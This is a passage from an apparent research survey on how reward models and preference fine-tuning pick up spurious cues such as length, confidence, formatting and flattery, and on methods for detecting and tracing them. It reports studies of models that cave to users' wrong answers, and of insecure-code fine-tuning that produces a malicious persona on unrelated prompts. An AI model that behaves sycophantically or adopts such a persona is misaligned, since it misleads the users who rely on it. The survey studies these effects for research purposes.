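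*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) roughly measures how much proposals in words leave out. The researchers had a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options, then condensed the reasons into a short list of dimensions. For chatbot responses, 15 such dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between embeddings, or 14% of what the best possible 15 directions would capture. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, the dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation, about half of the possible maximum. The figure for chatbot responses exaggerates how much is left out, because the researchers compared responses drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of the variation was probably in subject matter. It still suggests that responses differ in many ways that a language model would not offer as reasons for a choice.

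### When the judge shares the bias

In the method of Wang and colleagues, an attribute counts as a bias only if the judge prefers responses without it. If the reward model and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both prefer confident answers, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search discards the attribute, however strong the preference. Shared preferences like this are plausible because language models learn from similar text and often from similar preference data. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little because the biases they found are plainly undesirable to people, but this does not show whether the search missed biases that the judge shares.

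The judge can also be wrong in the other direction. One of the 17 candidates is suggesting that someone who believes in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some people would find this patronising and others considerate, so a reward model that favours it isn't clearly mistaken.

*BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar search to judges. A judge compares responses that the researchers have altered using known biases, and explains the choices it gets wrong. Another language model, the teacher, looks for new biases in the mistakes and explanations, and a validation step tests whether they are significant. A teacher with the same bias as the judge could still miss it. Using several judges from different developers would help with biases that only one of them has, but exposing a preference they all share would require ratings from people who had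 enough time to check the answers.

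## Testing reliance by editing responses

Several methods in the previous section, such as UNMASK, test a proposed cue with a *counterfactual edit*. A language model rewrites a response to add or remove the cue, and the researchers check whether the trained model's output changes.

The studies below try to measure how much a known cue matters. Averaging over many edited responses gives the size of the effect, and asking people to choose between the same two versions of a response shows whether they share the preference.

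### Rewriting twice

Editing models often change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by adding spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the spelling. In one example, the original began with "It" and had a reward of −7.6, while the rewrite began with "Great" and had a reward of −5.6. Attributing the whole difference to the first letter would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

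Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewritten versions. In the example, the second rewrite began with "It" again, had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. For a response $y$ that has the feature, with $\text{Re}(y,0)$ for the rewrite that removes it and $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ for one that adds it, the estimate is

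$$r\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

Both versions have now passed through the editing model, so unintended changes such as corrected spelling cancel out. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct under two assumptions. The editor's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the reward must not depend on whether the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening a text usually adds content and shortening it usually removes some.

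Double rewriting gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses on several reward models that ranked highly at the time. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlations in earlier sections, but it doesn't explain why balancing the training data by length changed reward models so much in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

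Adding a feature can also have a different effect from removing it. When He and colleagues tested the explanations from their best RewardExplainer model, adding the behaviour raised the reward in 65% of cases and removing it lowered the reward in 59%. About 27% of the explanations passed only one of the two tests.

### Skew and miscalibration

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies double rewriting to five cues: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the reward of the version with more of the cue minus the reward of the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most human raters prefer the version with more of the cue and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

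$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb 1[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i\big|\mathbb 1[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority. The ideal skew is the same as people's, which need not be 50%. A model can match people's skew and still be miscalibrated, because if it and the raters each prefer the flattering version half the time, they could agree on every pair or on none.

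The researchers used 100 questions for each cue, and GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair of answers. The researchers tested four reward models and three chat models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

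The models favoured the version with more of the cue in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. Reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time, with miscalibration above 50%. Structured answers won 89.5% of the time, but people liked them about as much, so miscalibration was only about 15%. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to people's, but the chat models chose the more agreeable answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

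Reward models preferred jargon 47.5% of the time and people preferred it 20.9% of the time, so the models had almost no preference about something people disliked. If the models had picked jargon at random 47.5% of the time, they would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs. Their actual disagreement rate, or miscalibration, was above 50%, so they were no better than chance at predicting people's preferences on these pairs.

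The researchers also correlated the difference in each cue with the choices made by a reward model and by people. The mean correlation over the five cues was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people.

### What else the edits changed

One published length edit starts from a short sentence about how exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version mentions jogging, cycling and at least 30 minutes a day, and it replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so the edit adds information and jargon as well as length. A vagueness edit also changes the format. The specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of short items with labels such as "Data Utilization". Since the models strongly prefer structured answers, part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. Double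 rewriting can't correct this, because the edit adds labels only when it makes an answer vaguer.

Smaller edits reduce the problem. He and colleagues have a language model quote the words that express a behaviour, then change those words and as little else as possible. To make "You can expect around 70% accuracy" more assertive, they replace "can" with "should". But even a short edit can change whether an answer is true. Their example of precise-sounding uncertainty adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the same sentence. The question provides no basis for that figure, so a lower score from a reward model would be justified.

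GPT-4o wrote all the flattery in this test, and a reward model might react differently to flattery in another model's style. Double rewriting makes the comparison fairer by putting both versions in GPT-4o's style, but it also makes both less like the original dataset's responses.

The human judgments are a weaker standard than the definition of miscalibration suggests. The paper reports agreement on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. For these two cues, the majority vote on a single pair is therefore very weak evidence of which response people prefer, and even a model with ideal judgment would often disagree with it. The human skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs, and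 33.7% for length is still clearly below half. Agreement was highest for vagueness (85.7%), but the three raters for that cue were among the paper's authors and knew what the test was for.

### Tracing the bias to the training data

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference data, so the researchers looked for the same cues in 2,500 of its response pairs. When only one response was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

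This supports a link between the training data and the models' preference for structure, which is also the cue where the models agree best with people. The case for jargon is weaker, because a rate of 54.4% is distinguishable from chance only with about 500 or more pairs that differ in jargon, and the reward models didn't favour jargon in the edited pairs. People did not favour length, vagueness or sycophancy overall in the edited pairs, and the training labels correlated with each of these cues about as much as people's choices did. The labels therefore don't obviously explain why the models prefer long and vague answers.

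The paper attributes these preferences to models amplifying slight patterns in the data. That is possible, since a reward model trained on WebGPT's data, which weakly favors longer responses, developed a strong preference for them. But the paper has no comparison model trained without the imbalance, and the three chat models, which were trained differently, showed some of the same biases. The preferences could also come from the language models that the reward models started from.

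The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which they had added a cue to the rejected response. This lowered the skew towards vagueness by 30 percentage points and the skew towards jargon by 26. Training on new labels can evidently change how much a model relies on a cue, but that doesn't show that the old labels caused the reliance. GPT-4o also made both the training edits and the test edits, so some of the improvement may be specific to how it writes vague responses.

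*DynaCF* (2026) ties the test more closely to the data by editing the chosen response in a preference pair. If $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $y^{\text{cf}}$ a version of $y^+$ with its formatting, padding or tone neutralised, the two margins are

$$m=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-),\qquad m^{\text{cf}}=r(x,y^{\text{cf}})-r(x,y^-).$$

The method records the size of the change in the margin, $|m-m^{\text{cf}}|$, and whether the margin after editing, $m^{\text{cf}}$, is negative. If the margin falls from 1.2 to −0.3, the reward model prefers the chosen response only because of its surface features. Skew can't show this because it compares two versions of one response without using the rejected response. However, the method gives a pair a sensitivity of zero if no valid edit exists, so a score of zero can mean that the pair couldn't be tested.

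### Five reward models on questions with known answers

*One Bias After Another* avoids the problem of unreliable raters by using questions with correct answers. It tests four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The table's first two result columns show how often each model scored a correct mathematics answer above an incorrect one, first when the correct answer was of ordinary length (171 words on average) and then when it was replaced by a longer version (477 words). The third shows the average loss of accuracy over four benchmarks when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The last shows how often the model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, counting only questions it got right without the suggestion.

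| Reward model | Right, ordinary length | Right, longer version | Loss from hedging (points) | Favours user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

The old model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it did very well when the right answer was also the longer one, so it was mostly responding to length. The newer models have the opposite bias, and the paper suggests that their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Another possibility is that the longer versions were worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote them, and any mistakes or rambling it introduced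 would also lower the reward.

The bias against hedging is strong even when hedging would be appropriate. Given two versions of the same wrong answer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher only 2.4% of the time. A language model trained to maximize this reward would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

Two of the paper's findings are new for reward models. One is that accuracy depends on the order of the answer options. The researchers moved the correct option among the four positions in multiple-choice mathematics questions and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models, which tended to favour the first option over the last. On MMLU, the newer models' accuracy varied by only 0.8 to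 5.3 points. Few preference pairs contain multiple-choice questions, so statistics on the labels would probably not have revealed this bias.

The other is a sensitivity to the style of particular language models. Let $s_m$ be the average log-probability per byte that language model $m$ assigns to a response. Subtracting the median of the same quantity over nine other models gives

$$\Delta s_m=s_m-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}s_p,$$

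which is high if the response is more typical of $m$ than of the others. Over 4,800 responses, the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some language models. By the paper's rough estimate, style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4–16% for those language models.

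This part of the study involved no edits, so the correlations could partly reflect answer quality. If a language model assigns relatively high probability to clear, correct answers, a good reward model's scores would correlate with those probabilities too. Having different models paraphrase the same answer would be a better test, provided the content stayed the same.

### Planting cues in fine-tuning data

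With real data, nobody knows how much a model should have learned from a cue. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) therefore planted cues in either 10% or 90% of the training data. It compared supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), DPO, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. The researchers trained 162 models, using three sizes of Llama model and nine planted patterns. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary test questions for five of the patterns, with 10% and then 90% of the data affected.

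| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: good answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics: all correct answers are between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a document: good answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a document: the answer is never near the start | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
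| Questions on a document: the good response is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning is better for questions about documents. Supervised fine-tuning did score higher on documents in most settings, but it also lost the most accuracy when the planted pattern became common.

The differences may also have little to do with the methods. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data and DPO made one, at about a seventh of the learning rate. DPO's accuracy on documents stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the researchers planted, as we would expect if training had hardly changed the models. A comparison with the models before fine-tuning would have shown whether it had.

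Accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. A model that adds a needless date to every answer can still answer correctly, so the steady accuracy in the first and third rows doesn't show that the models ignored the cue. A more direct test would be to add a date to an answer, or remove one, and compare the probabilities that the trained model assigns to the two versions. Running this test on models trained with planted cues would also show how well editing tests detect reliance when its source is known.

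### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

If an edit test shows that a reward model relies on length, the developer may subtract a length penalty from the reward and run the test again. Lamparth and colleagues show that the second test can find no reliance on length even though the language model trained on the corrected reward develops a different unwanted behavior. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

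It happens because cues are correlated and because training changes which responses the language model writes. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the starting one, and the best achievable policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the reward is $a$ times length plus $b$ times confidence. If both features are normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting model's responses, and their correlation is $\rho$, training shifts their averages by

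$$\text{length: }\frac{a+\rho b}{\beta},\qquad \text{confidence: }\frac{b+\rho a}{\beta}.$$

Longer answers tend to contain more hedging, so take $\rho=-0.5$, and set $a=b=\beta=1$. Average length and average confidence then both rise by 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length ($a=0$), length instead falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before, because the reward for length had limited the rise in confidence by encouraging longer, more hedged answers.

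In this example, the reward model's reliance on confidence, $b$, does not change. An edit that adds confidence would raise the reward by the same amount before and after the correction, so even testing both cues would not reveal the problem. The result also depends on the starting model. With $\rho=0$, removing the reward for length has no effect on confidence, and with $\rho=0.5$, it makes confidence rise by 1 instead of 1.5.

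Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models and apply the same correction to the same reward model in each case. The four outcomes are success, success with a side effect, substitution, and overcorrection, yet every score computed on a fixed evaluation set is identical across the cases. Knowing the true quality of each response in that set doesn't help, because the trained models write different responses.

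They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the table above, with and without a penalty on each token. As the penalty increased, the average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was clearly responsible.

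It is less clear that a shift towards confidence explains the damage. The rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy, and a strong penalty on length could reduce accuracy more directly, for example by cutting reasoning short. Sycophancy, another cue that might have replaced length, did not change significantly.

A second experiment tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four newer models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. For one model, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers also became 3.6 points less accurate in mathematics. This is overcorrection, or possibly substitution, which the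 researchers could not rule out because they did not measure other cues.

Real responses contain the kind of correlation that substitution depends on. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to online posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although it didn't noticeably do so in their training experiment.

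Researchers who surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases found none that reported enough to rule out a shift to another cue. They recommend comparing the language model's responses before and after a correction, with at least two starting models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness each time. A version that takes less compute is to skip the training, sample many responses to each prompt, and examine those that the corrected reward model scores highest. Both versions would miss a shift to a cue that nobody measured.

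## Tracing cues through training

Editing a response can show that a finished model relies on a cue, but it doesn't show which training examples taught the model to do so. To find out, researchers can retrain the model without some examples, or estimate how the model would change if an example counted for more during training. They can also look at how fine-tuning changed the model's weights.

### Training with and without each pair

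Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much better a reward model predicts an annotator's choice when it has trained on that very pair. This quantity is called *counterfactual memorisation*:

$$\text{CM}=\mathbb E\big[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb E\big[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair held out}\big].$$

Here $P(y^+\succ y^-)$ is the model's probability that the chosen response wins, averaged over many training runs. Suppose this probability is 95% for models that trained on a pair and 40% for models that didn't. The CM is 0.55, so nothing the models learned from other pairs predicts this choice. If the two figures are 95% and 90%, the CM is 0.05, and the pair follows a rule that the models learned from other pairs. A pair with 35% and 30% has the same CM, so the researchers also analysed the two terms separately.

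The study used 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, it trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B on different subsets, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. Each subset included either all of a user's pairs or none, because a model could otherwise learn that person's tastes from their other choices. Accuracy on new pairs was best after one pass through the data, but training continued for three to give the models time to memorise.

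To explain the scores, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every response for 84 features, such as length, emotion, refusal and flattery, and added the datasets' information about users and response writers. A small neural network that predicted CM from these features reached an $R^2$ of 0.39 on PRISM and 0.33 on Community Alignment.

### Model identity, recruitment waves and length

The strongest predictor of memorisation was which of PRISM's 21 language models had written a response, although the reward models were never given this information. They had evidently learned to recognise each model's style. When a response from a usually popular model lost, the reward models predicted the result badly unless they had trained on that pair.

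The reward models ranked the 21 models much as users did, so some of what they learned probably reflects quality. But they did worse at comparing two answers from the same model, where a rule that favours the style of certain models doesn't help.

In Community Alignment, where all the responses have the same writer, the user's education mattered instead. The reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education when those people were left out of training. Almost all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they raised, and concluded that the models had memorised an artefact of how the data were collected.

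The evidence for this is weaker than for model identity. Recruitment wave and education overlap almost completely, so the data can't separate their effects. Random labels would also produce high memorisation, because a model can only learn a random label by training on it. If second-wave users chose less carefully, the result would look the same.

When the chosen response was longer or more complex, the models tended to predict the choice without having trained on the pair. They had to memorise pairs in which the chosen response was shorter or the annotator preferred a refusal. A sparse autoencoder trained on PRISM similarly showed that the most heavily memorised pairs tended to have very brief chosen responses, some only one word long.

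This shows that the models apply the length rule to new pairs, which a win rate does not show. It also means that accuracy on the training data can hide reliance on length, since a model that has memorised the exceptions to the rule gets them right.

The main drawback is the amount of training required, since even 25 runs per dataset leave only five in which a given pair is held out. If the predicted probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of five has a standard error of about 0.09, which is large for judging a single pair. A smaller repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated scores, so the broad patterns probably don't depend on one model size. The links between features and memorisation are only associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues say establishing causes would take controlled edits to the models' internal representations.

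### Finding the pairs that teach a preference for style

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate the effect of each pair from a single trained model. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on about 74,500 pairs of Skywork preference data. They then sampled many slightly different sets of weights $w$ close to the trained ones, favouring those that still fit the training data. For each set of weights, they recorded the loss $\ell_z(w)$ on a training pair $z$, the average training loss $L(w)$, and the loss $\phi(w)$ on a benchmark. The *susceptibility* of the benchmark loss to the pair is

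$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\;\ell_z(w)-L(w)\big].$$

If the model weights that fit the pair unusually well also do well on the benchmark, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Counting that pair more heavily in training should then lower the benchmark loss.

The benchmark, RM-Bench, has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response is longer or more formatted in the Easy comparisons, matches the incorrect one in style in the Normal comparisons, and is shorter or less formatted in the Hard comparisons. A training pair that lowers the loss on Easy comparisons and raises it on Hard ones therefore makes the model rely more on style.

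Wang and colleagues converted the susceptibilities into a weight for each pair, designed to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
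| All pairs weighted equally | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Pairs weighted by susceptibility | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The difference in accuracy between the Easy and Hard comparisons fell from 45 points to 17, so the susceptibilities picked out pairs that matter for style. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons fell slightly, so the model did not get better at judging content. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, and accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points.

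A pair's influence depended on more than its difference in length. Its weight correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how many more words the chosen response had than the rejected one, and weighting pairs by length alone worked far worse. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no correlation with formatting, although RM-Bench tests for both length and formatting.

### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

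RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right answer is to help. The new weights also lowered accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these requests by 44.1 points, which let the researchers test whether the weights could explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues were suspicious of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was chosen over a short refusal. Downweighting such pairs would reduce the preference for length, but it would also remove examples that teach the model to prefer helping. They searched for refusals and found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

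When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained, changing nothing else, accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the improvement on the Hard comparisons remained. This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the drop in accuracy.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The results are partly reusable, since the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The method needs a benchmark that already measures the bias, so it can only trace known cues to their source.

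### Choosing ties by their effect on reliance

Tie training, described in the first section, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each such pair would reduce reliance on those features. It measures reliance by the *spurious energy* $E$, the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the difference in reward between two responses. $E$ is zero if those features never affect the comparison.

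For a log-linear model trained on $N$ pairs, adding tie $j$ with a small weight lowers $E$ in proportion to

$$A_j=\frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle\nabla_sE,\;K_s^{-1}d_j\big\rangle.$$

The margin $m_j$ is the difference in reward between the two tied responses under the current model, and $d_j$ is their difference in spurious features. The gradient $\nabla_sE$ gives the change to the spurious weights that would raise $E$ fastest, and $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary training pairs resist such changes. If the model already scores the two responses equally, $m_j$ is zero and training on the tie has no effect. A negative $A_j$ means that the tie would increase reliance on spurious features. In simulations that added one tie at a time, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change in reliance 99.8% of the time.

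Computing $A_j$ exactly requires knowing the spurious features, so Moya and colleagues also tried ranking ties by the size of the margin $m_j$ alone. This amounts to an editing test on every candidate, because two equally good responses should get equal rewards. If ties vary in the same ways as ordinary pairs and that variation follows a bell curve, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

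They tested this on hotel comparisons like those in the first section and on a safety dataset with emojis added mostly to the safe responses. They reversed the correlations in the test data. A small Llama model got 92.1% of hotel comparisons right with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

The method ranks candidate ties, so it doesn't directly show which existing pairs created the reliance on the cue. Replacing the tie's gradient with an ordinary pair's would estimate how much that pair adds to the reliance, but the experiments did not test this. They also required knowing how to change the cue without changing quality, which is easy for emojis but hard for length.

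### Reading a hidden factor from the weights

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* presents GRASP, a method that needs no list of cues or benchmark for them. The paper's main example is the insecure-code data from the section on clustering. Training on this data can teach a model a malicious persona that also appears on unrelated prompts, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

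GRASP starts with an ordinary fine-tune using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds a low-rank update $\Delta W$ to each. A singular value decomposition splits the update into components. Each one responds to a single direction $v$ in the layer's input and writes a single direction $u$ to its output, and the components come in order of strength. The strongest should be the hidden factor if three assumptions hold:

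1. The factor is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, $u_Sv_S^\top$, with a strength $\alpha_i>0$ that can vary.
2. The task is complex. Its average push, $\mu_T$, is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, because insecure code covers everything from database attacks to passwords left in a program.
3. The factor is surprising. Its average strength $\bar\alpha_S$ is much larger than the size of the task's push, $\|\mu_T\|_F$, and than the sampling noise, $\tau/\sqrt N$. The starting model doesn't expect code to come with malicious intent, so it has a lot to learn.

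Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the directions of the strongest component, and let $M=|u_S^\top u_1|\,|v_S^\top v_1|$ measure how well it matches the factor, with 1 for an exact match. The paper proves a limit on the mismatch:

$$1-M\;\le\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{r_T}}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_T\|_F}{\bar\alpha_S}+O\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha_S}\Big).$$

The last term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the term before it depends only on how varied the task is and how surprising the factor is. Suppose the task covers 25 directions and the dataset is very large. If the factor's push is ten times as strong as the task's, the match is at least 0.96. If they are equally strong, the guarantee drops to 0.6, and if the factor is a third as strong, the guarantee falls below zero and is uninformative.

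### Three tests of the hidden factor

To test whether the strongest component carried the malicious persona, the researchers discarded the first fine-tuned model and trained again, removing that component from every gradient. If the component did carry the persona, the new model should still learn to write insecure code but answer other questions normally. The table compares the two fine-tuned models. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers.

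| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary → GRASP | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32-billion-parameter model) | misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% → 0.0% | insecure completions: 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion) | misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% → 0.5% | match to the training style, out of 5: 2.28 → 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts (1.5 billion) | probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics | 0.473 → 0.397 | financial content, out of 5: 0.77 → 0.99 |

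The insecure-code result is the most convincing. The misalignment disappeared and the model kept nearly all of the coding behaviour, although it needed three passes through the data instead of two. A direction derived from labelled examples of misaligned answers worked less well, and misalignment returned to 3.3% after a second pass. The improvement in the medical test comes from a small number of answers. Roughly 20 of 800 were misaligned before and 4 after.

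The political test used real Reddit posts, 2,385 right-leaning and 1,022 neutral. Before fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. But the original model scored 1.69 on financial content and both fine-tuned versions scored worse, so the test shows less about whether the method preserves a useful skill.

In all three cases, the researchers knew what the hidden factor was and chose data that plausibly fit the assumptions. If the factor were unknown, they would have only the vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$, which are long lists of numbers. They could try to identify the factor by comparing answers from the two fine-tuned models.

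The strongest component explained 60% of the variance of the update in the medical test and 63% in the political one. The paper takes this as a sign of a single dominant factor. Without the same measurement on clean data, it is hard to know how unusual these percentages are.

### Whether length is surprising enough

GRASP would probably miss a preference for length in most preference data. A model that has already been instruction-tuned is likely to associate good answers with long, detailed ones. More examples of the same pattern would change its weights only a little, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

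The paper counts this as an advantage, arguing that an association the model already predicts is natural and should be left alone. That is reasonable for an educational tone in a coding lesson, but a predictable association can still be spurious. Earlier training may have made the model favour length for no good reason, and the same preference in the new dataset would then not stand out. The reward model that preferred bold text without seeing any in its preference data may be an example.

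Length also fits the first assumption badly. Every example of malicious code pushes the model towards the same persona, but if the longer response wins 62% of pairs, those pairs push the model towards longer responses and the other 38% push it towards shorter ones. If every pair pushes equally hard, the average push is 24% as strong as the push from a single pair.

How much length contributes to the update depends on the starting model. A model that normally answers in one sentence would assign low probability to 400-word answers, so length might dominate the update from training on them. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model would be a good test because its scores were strongly correlated with length. If removing the strongest component from its training greatly reduced that correlation, length would be easier to detect this way than the theory suggests.

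The main evidence for the surprise assumption is also indirect. When other researchers presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the model trained on it did not become misaligned. The paper's explanation is that the factor was unsurprising in this case. But the model could instead have learned a strong, harmless educational persona, and only the size of its weight changes would distinguish the two explanations.

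### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

A model can learn a trait from preference data even when no single pair shows it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, then challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

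The preference dataset was Dolci, which was used earlier to predict the outcome of DPO from sparse features. In almost half of it, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on those pairs, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

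They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. Most of the variation in how often the trained models gave in was explained by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ ($R^2=0.76$), where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the writers of the chosen and rejected responses gave in. The logarithm appears because the DPO reward that best fits such labels is the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities for a response. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses had at least as strong an effect as DPO. Imitating only the chosen responses produced less than half the increase.

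Inspecting the text of the pairs did not reveal the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A text search found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in to the user in these. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so the labels appeared to discourage sycophancy.

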